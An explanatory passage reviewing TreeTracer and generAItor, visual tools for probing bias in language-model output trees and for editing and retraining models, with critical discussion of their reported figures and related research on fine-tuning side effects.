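Two years after generAItor, some of the same team presented TreeTracer, a tool for finding bias that summarizes many trees in a different way (Pelossi, Sevastjanova, Spinner and El-Assady, 2026, *Exposing the Unsaid*). They credit generAItor with pioneering the tree-in-the-loop approach but criticize it for being unable to condense a large number of trees. With generAItor, someone comparing 15 female names with 15 male ones has to read 30 separate trees and average them mentally.

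TreeTracer builds one merged tree for each group in six steps:

1. The user clicks on a word in the prompt and chooses one or two lists of substitutes, such as female names and male names. The lists come from ConceptNet, a public network of concepts, or from a helper language model, and the user can edit them.
2. The model under study continues each version of the prompt several times. TreeTracer records the token probabilities, joins word pieces into whole words and cuts each text off at the end of its first sentence.
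3. A parser works out the grammatical structure of every sentence.
4. The program groups sentences with similar structures and keeps the largest groups for display.
5. The helper model sorts nouns, adjectives and names into categories by their meaning in context, so that a river bank and a savings bank stay apart. The user can correct its decisions.
6. The program merges words that have the same text, category and preceding path. It draws the result as a Sankey diagram, a chart that shows quantities as bands of varying width.

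In the case studies, step 2 uses sampling instead of beam search. The merged tree therefore shows texts that the model tends to produce, which a beam search tree may not contain. However, step 4 hides unusual sentences. To compensate, TreeTracer makes a word's box taller if many of the hidden sentences also contained it. It adds up the word's probabilities over all sentences but divides by the number of displayed ones. In the paper's example, 50 sentences lead to "research" and only 5 are displayed. If the word had a probability of 0.3 each time, its height would be 50 × 0.3 / 5 = 3. Pelossi and colleagues call this a "global probability", but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the height is better treated as a rough signal of hidden sentences.

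### The contrastive ratio

TreeTracer's most useful addition deals with words that appear in one group's tree and not in the other's. Such a word may still have had a fair probability in the second group and simply not have come up. The tool therefore goes back to the model, inserts every substitute from both lists before the same path, and asks for the word's probability each time. It averages the results within each group and computes

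R = P(t | A) / (P(t | A) + P(t | B)),

where t is the word and A and B are the two groups. In the example from the paper, t is "she". Its probability is 0.80 after a sentence about a nurse and 0.60 after one about a receptionist, an average of 0.70. For a doctor and a mechanic it is 0.15 and 0.05, an average of 0.10. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, and a value of 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups. The ratio leaves out how likely the word is overall: averages of 0.007 and 0.001 would also give 0.875, although the model would then hardly ever write the word.

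Pelossi and colleagues applied this to the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", which is almost the same as the one in the earlier GPT-2 case. They used Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, and sampled 15 sentences for each of 15 names per gender, or 225 sentences per group.

| Word | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| doctor | 40.7% | 59.3% |
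| teacher | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| professional | 31.4% | 68.6% |

"Lawyer" is close to even, while "professional", which was often followed by "soccer player" or "musician", is more than twice as probable after a male name. Pelossi and colleagues count "doctor" among the words on which the model is relatively fair and "teacher" as a sign of remaining bias, but the figures do not support treating them differently, since they are 9.3 and 10.2 points from an even split. The paper also gives no measure of how much the results vary between names, so it is hard to tell whether small differences are meaningful.

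The table and the earlier GPT-2 case differ too much for a comparison to show progress. The models are different, the earlier case used beam search with one name per gender, and Pelossi and colleagues report no ratio for "nurse", the word that stood out for Jessica. They also call the model "Apertus-8B-Base" but describe it as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether the figures come from a raw model or one its developers had already trained to behave well.

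The other case studies have similar comparison problems. With the prompt "The [placeholder] person was known for", GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, gave "religious" a ratio of 80.5% towards Arab nationalities over Western ones, a clear difference within one model. Another case uses a question about how to apply a substance that supposedly cures a viral infection. GPT-2 XL recommended ammonia, while the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model refused. Pelossi and colleagues credit Apertus's safety training for the refusal, but the models also differ greatly in size, and GPT-2 XL was never trained to answer questions.

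### TreeTracer's user study and limits

Seven computer science students tried TreeTracer in one-hour sessions. They first used generAItor with the prompt "[Placeholder] decided to work as" and several male and female names. According to Pelossi and colleagues, the number of similar trees overwhelmed the students. They then repeated the task in TreeTracer and tried their own prompts. They gave TreeTracer 76.9 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, against an industry average of 68. One student found the suggested word lists limiting because "Mongolia" has no obvious contrast in the way that "man" has "woman".

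TreeTracer's abstract states that the study confirms a lower cognitive load and effective support in detecting bias, but the paper reports no measurements of either. The students did not rate generAItor on the same scale as TreeTracer, they all used generAItor first, and nobody checked how many biases they found with each tool. Their difficulty with many separate trees is still believable, and it fits the criticism that motivated TreeTracer.

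The merged view requires generating and parsing hundreds of sentences, which takes a lot of computing. Higher temperatures produce so many different sentence structures that the grouping no longer works. The helper model may also introduce its own biases into the word lists and categories. TreeTracer varies only the chosen word in the prompt, and Pelossi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change elsewhere, such as in punctuation, could alter the results, as the extra space did in the question about India's GDP.

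## Editing the text and retraining the model

A user who dislikes part of a tree can change the text, which Spinner and colleagues call output adaptation, or change the model, which they call model adaptation. Correcting a word in the tree affects only the current text. The corrected word becomes part of the model's input, so the model's next predictions may change, but its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. If the user enters the same prompt the next day, the model can make the same mistake again. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect carries over into later sessions and can reach any prompt, including ones unrelated to the correction.

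### Ways to edit the tree

The simplest edit is to choose a runner-up branch that the search has already found, by marking its last node as the end of the text. If no branch is good enough, the user can type over a node, or delete it and everything below it.

The user can also start a new search from any node. This is useful after a correction, because the words below the corrected node were predicted from the old wording. If someone changes "cat" to "parrot" in the running example, the model's prediction of "sat" is still based on "cat".

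Ontological replacement is for users who want a different word but can't think of one. The tool finds suggestions in four steps:

1. It hides the word in its sentence and has BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, propose the 200 most likely words.
2. It combines values from layers 8 to 11 of BERT into an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each proposed word.
3. It compares these with embeddings for topics. The topics come from BabelNet, a large network of concepts that sorts words into domains, such as biology, and subdomains, such as animals. Their embeddings come from ARES, a collection that represents word meanings in the same space as BERT's embeddings.
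4. It assigns a word to a topic if the two share nearest neighbours in that space, and lists the words by domain.

Grouping the words makes it practical to offer so many in one menu. The suggestions come from BERT, so they give no information about the model that wrote the text. Spinner writes in his thesis that they can lie completely outside that model's distribution, meaning that its training data did not contain them. This is unlikely for ordinary words. Usually, GPT-2 ranked the suggested word too low for the search to keep it.

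### An article on the United States

Spinner and colleagues demonstrate the edits with a newspaper writer who has a fact sheet and wants to write a short article on the United States. The writer gives GPT-2 the opening "The United States of America" and sets the beam width to 3. The main branch soon starts repeating itself, with "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". The writer switches to the second-best branch, which continues "of immigrants from all over the globe", and runs further predictions from there.

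GPT-2 later writes that the country has "more than 1.5 million people". The author changes this to 331 million and adds a GDP of $25.035 trillion. GPT-2 then writes that America is the largest economy in the world. The GDP figure probably steered the text towards the economy, without any change to the model's weights. The author could correct the population because the fact sheet had the right number. Spinner and colleagues do not report whether GPT-2 assigned the wrong number a low probability. A low probability might have warned someone without a fact sheet.

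To check the article's range, the author opens a map of its topics, which the tool builds from the same BabelNet domains. The map shows society, politics, places and feelings. When GPT-2 generates "a nation of immigrants" again, the author asks for replacements, picks "democracy" from the political ones, and ends the article with "The USA is a nation of democracy." The word suits the topic, but the phrase is not normal English, so the user still has to judge whether a suggestion fits. Finally, the author retrains the model on the text, hoping it will pick up the author's style and vocabulary.

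### The study with six non-experts

Six non-experts tried the same task with GPT-2 Base, the smallest version of the model. Like the linguists, they worked in pair-analytics sessions and then answered a questionnaire and an interviewer's questions. Their sessions lasted 15 to 25 minutes. All six found the workspace easy to use.

The tree helped participants to notice repetitions quickly and discard them. They also said that the alternative branches, manual edits and suggested words gave them new ideas and helped to "keep the ball rolling". However, they felt that the tool required too much manual effort, and some suggested generating a whole sentence at a time or putting whole sentences into the nodes. This complaint is a problem for El-Assady's principle of getting the greatest gain from the least human feedback.

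One participant described the model as "working against him" while he tried to steer it. Spinner and colleagues added retraining in response, just as they had added the sentiment colours after another participant's remark. They did not show retraining to the participants, citing a lack of time, so the study provides no evidence that retraining solves the problem. Nobody wrote the article in a chat window or an ordinary text editor for comparison, so the study supports the claim that beginners can use the editing functions, but not that they write better or faster with them.

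### How retraining works

To retrain the model, the user opens the menu on a node and clicks "re-train to here". The tool takes the text from the root to that node and runs one fine-tuning step in the background. The standard way to train such a model is to reduce the loss

L = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

which is high when the model finds the text improbable. An algorithm called AdamW works out how to change each weight so that the loss falls, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate, which controls the size of the move, is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

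The loss covers every token in the passage, even though the user may have typed only a few of them. In the example, GPT-2 wrote much of the article, so retraining would reinforce the model's existing tendencies along with the author's corrections. The user can save a snapshot of the model beforehand and return to it if the retrained version starts to produce nonsense.

### Effects on a single word

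Spinner and colleagues first tested whether retraining the model on a sentence makes a chosen word in that sentence more likely. The table shows the word's probability and, in brackets, its rank among all possible next tokens.

| Sentence | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After you've watched this movie you'll be **deaf** | 0.000012 (1,964) | 0.000181 (466) | 0.010252 (13) |
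| Behind the trees had hidden a giant **gnome** | 0.001175 (143) | 0.002569 (58) | 0.009681 (10) |
| The american bullfrog is the largest **animal** | 0.046493 (4) | 0.260536 (1) | 0.828726 (1) |

For "gnome", the numbers refer to its first token, "gn". They conclude that one or two steps are mostly enough to increase a word's probability significantly. The probability rises about 850-fold for "deaf", 8-fold for "gnome" and 18-fold for "animal". After two steps, "deaf" and "gnome" are still at only about 1% and rank too low to appear in a new tree with a beam width of 3, but "animal" has displaced almost every alternative.

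The figures for "deaf" are also inconsistent. In the text of the paper, its probability is 0.000834 after two steps and 0.315 after four, while the table gives 0.010252 after two, about twelve times as much. The sentence has a comma after "movie" in the text but not in the table, though this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the starting probability and rank are identical. Spinner's thesis repeats both versions. The probability rises in both, but it is uncertain how many clicks a correction needs to take lasting effect.

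### Adapting to film reviews

In the other test, Spinner and colleagues examined whether a small amount of training text can adapt the model to a whole type of writing. They used film reviews from the IMDB dataset, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Base 100 times, starting each time from the original model, on 20 reviews, then 40, and so on up to 2,000.

Spinner and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was mostly between 25 and 30 on the reviews used for training and between 40 and 45 on the test reviews. Both tended to fall as the number of reviews grew, and the researchers conclude that a few hundred reviews are enough for the model to adapt.

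The improvement on new reviews was small. If the test perplexity stayed between 40 and 45, going from 20 reviews to 2,000 lowered it by about 11% at most. generAItor gives no value for GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so the effect of the first 20 reviews is unknown. A few hundred texts is also a lot for someone who edits word by word, since each participant in the study worked on one article.

Film reviews also differ from the text that generAItor's users would produce. People wrote the reviews from start to finish, while an edited tree mixes the model's sentences with a few human changes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied this kind of data directly. They point out that an edit can teach a model in three ways:

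- The model can train on the edited text, as generAItor does.
- It can learn to prefer the edited version to the original.
- It can treat the amount of editing as a cost and learn to reduce it.

Training on the edited text works less well if users only partly repair a poor answer, because the model then copies the remaining faults. Comparing the original and edited answers still shows which is better. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got the best results by combining methods. When the author rejects the loop about immigrants in generAItor and chooses "from all over the globe", the tree already contains both texts needed for such a comparison, but retraining uses only the preferred one.

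### Side effects on other prompts

Spinner and colleagues write that they did not see the model lose its ability to generalize to other contexts, but they report no measurement of this. As an early sign of wider adaptation, they mention that "hooked" became more likely relative to "able" as a continuation of the sentence about the movie. They trained on that same sentence, so the change is weak evidence about other prompts.

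In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how similar training affects other prompts. They trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, at the same learning rate as generAItor. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. To measure this leakage, they divided the word's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged the result over prompts on the same theme.

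The leakage was common when the word's probability in the training text was below about 0.001 before training, and rare when it was higher. By this measure, "deaf" (0.000012) is a risky word to train on, "gnome" is close to the threshold and "animal" is fairly safe. Users mostly type a word by hand when the tree does not offer it, and such words often have low probabilities, so manual corrections are the edits most likely to cause leakage. Spinner and colleagues warn of a different danger, that a word which is already likely can quickly become too dominant in its own sentence.

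Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-2, and they mixed each new text with other training material. The pattern was clear after a model had seen a text only three times. A single click in generAItor gives the model less exposure than that, but "deaf" needed four steps to reach first place in the version of the test described in the generAItor paper's text. Sun and colleagues also found that a writer could reduce the leakage by leading up to the surprising word with related ones, for example by describing a bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. This cut the leakage by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models, and the models still learned the original text.

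Repeated retraining can also overwrite earlier edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 factual edits, training on each one until the model had learned it before moving to the next. By the end, the model reproduced only 75.3% of them, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When they went through the whole set several times instead, it reproduced 99.7%. Training on several examples at once also did less harm to the model's general abilities. generAItor takes only one training step per click, so each edit should do less damage, but it also trains on one text at a time. Collecting a session's edits and training on them together would probably be safer.

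Even a successful edit can disturb unrelated answers. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, tested Yang and colleagues' improved method with 3,000 edits from a dataset of deliberately false facts. Llama 3 8B learned 99.8% of them, but its score for keeping its earlier answers to unrelated prompts fell from 100 to 1.9. Jeong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss, which favors a higher probability for the chosen token but does not control the probabilities of other tokens.

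Their own method stops raising the chosen token's probability once it reaches a set level, and tries to keep the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportion. In the running example, "cat" starts at 0.5, "dog" at 0.4 and all other words at 0.1. If training raises "dog" to 0.85, the remaining 0.15 should still be split five to one, with 0.125 for "cat" and 0.025 for the rest. The method raised the score for unrelated prompts to 44.8, which is still a large loss. A generAItor user would make far fewer than 3,000 edits, so these results don't predict the damage from a few edits, but they do show that success on the edited sentence is no evidence that other answers are intact. Users can make a rough check by comparing the snapshot's tree for an unrelated prompt with the retrained model's.

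### Whether corrections make the model more accurate

Retraining makes a text more probable whether or not it is true. For example, two steps raised the probability of "animal" to 0.83 in the sentence about the bullfrog, although the completed sentence is false. When the author corrects the population to 331 million, the article becomes accurate, but Spinner and colleagues don't report testing whether retraining also makes the model more accurate. That would require prompting it for the population in different words and checking that it still gives the correct populations of other countries.

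Other studies suggest that the correction would only partly carry over. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, the model that had learned 99.8% of the edits scored only 55.8% on reworded prompts. According to *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), fine-tuned models can also fail to reverse a relation they have learned or to draw simple conclusions from it.

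Training a model on new facts can also make it forget old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had been able to recall fell from 93% to 78%. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the new facts, so learning the new facts caused the drop. The drop shrank to about two percentage points when they penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier, frozen copy. A snapshot in generAItor could serve as that copy.

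The author could also put the fact sheet in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* found that models often use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. The author would have to supply the facts again for each new article, but the model's weights would not change.
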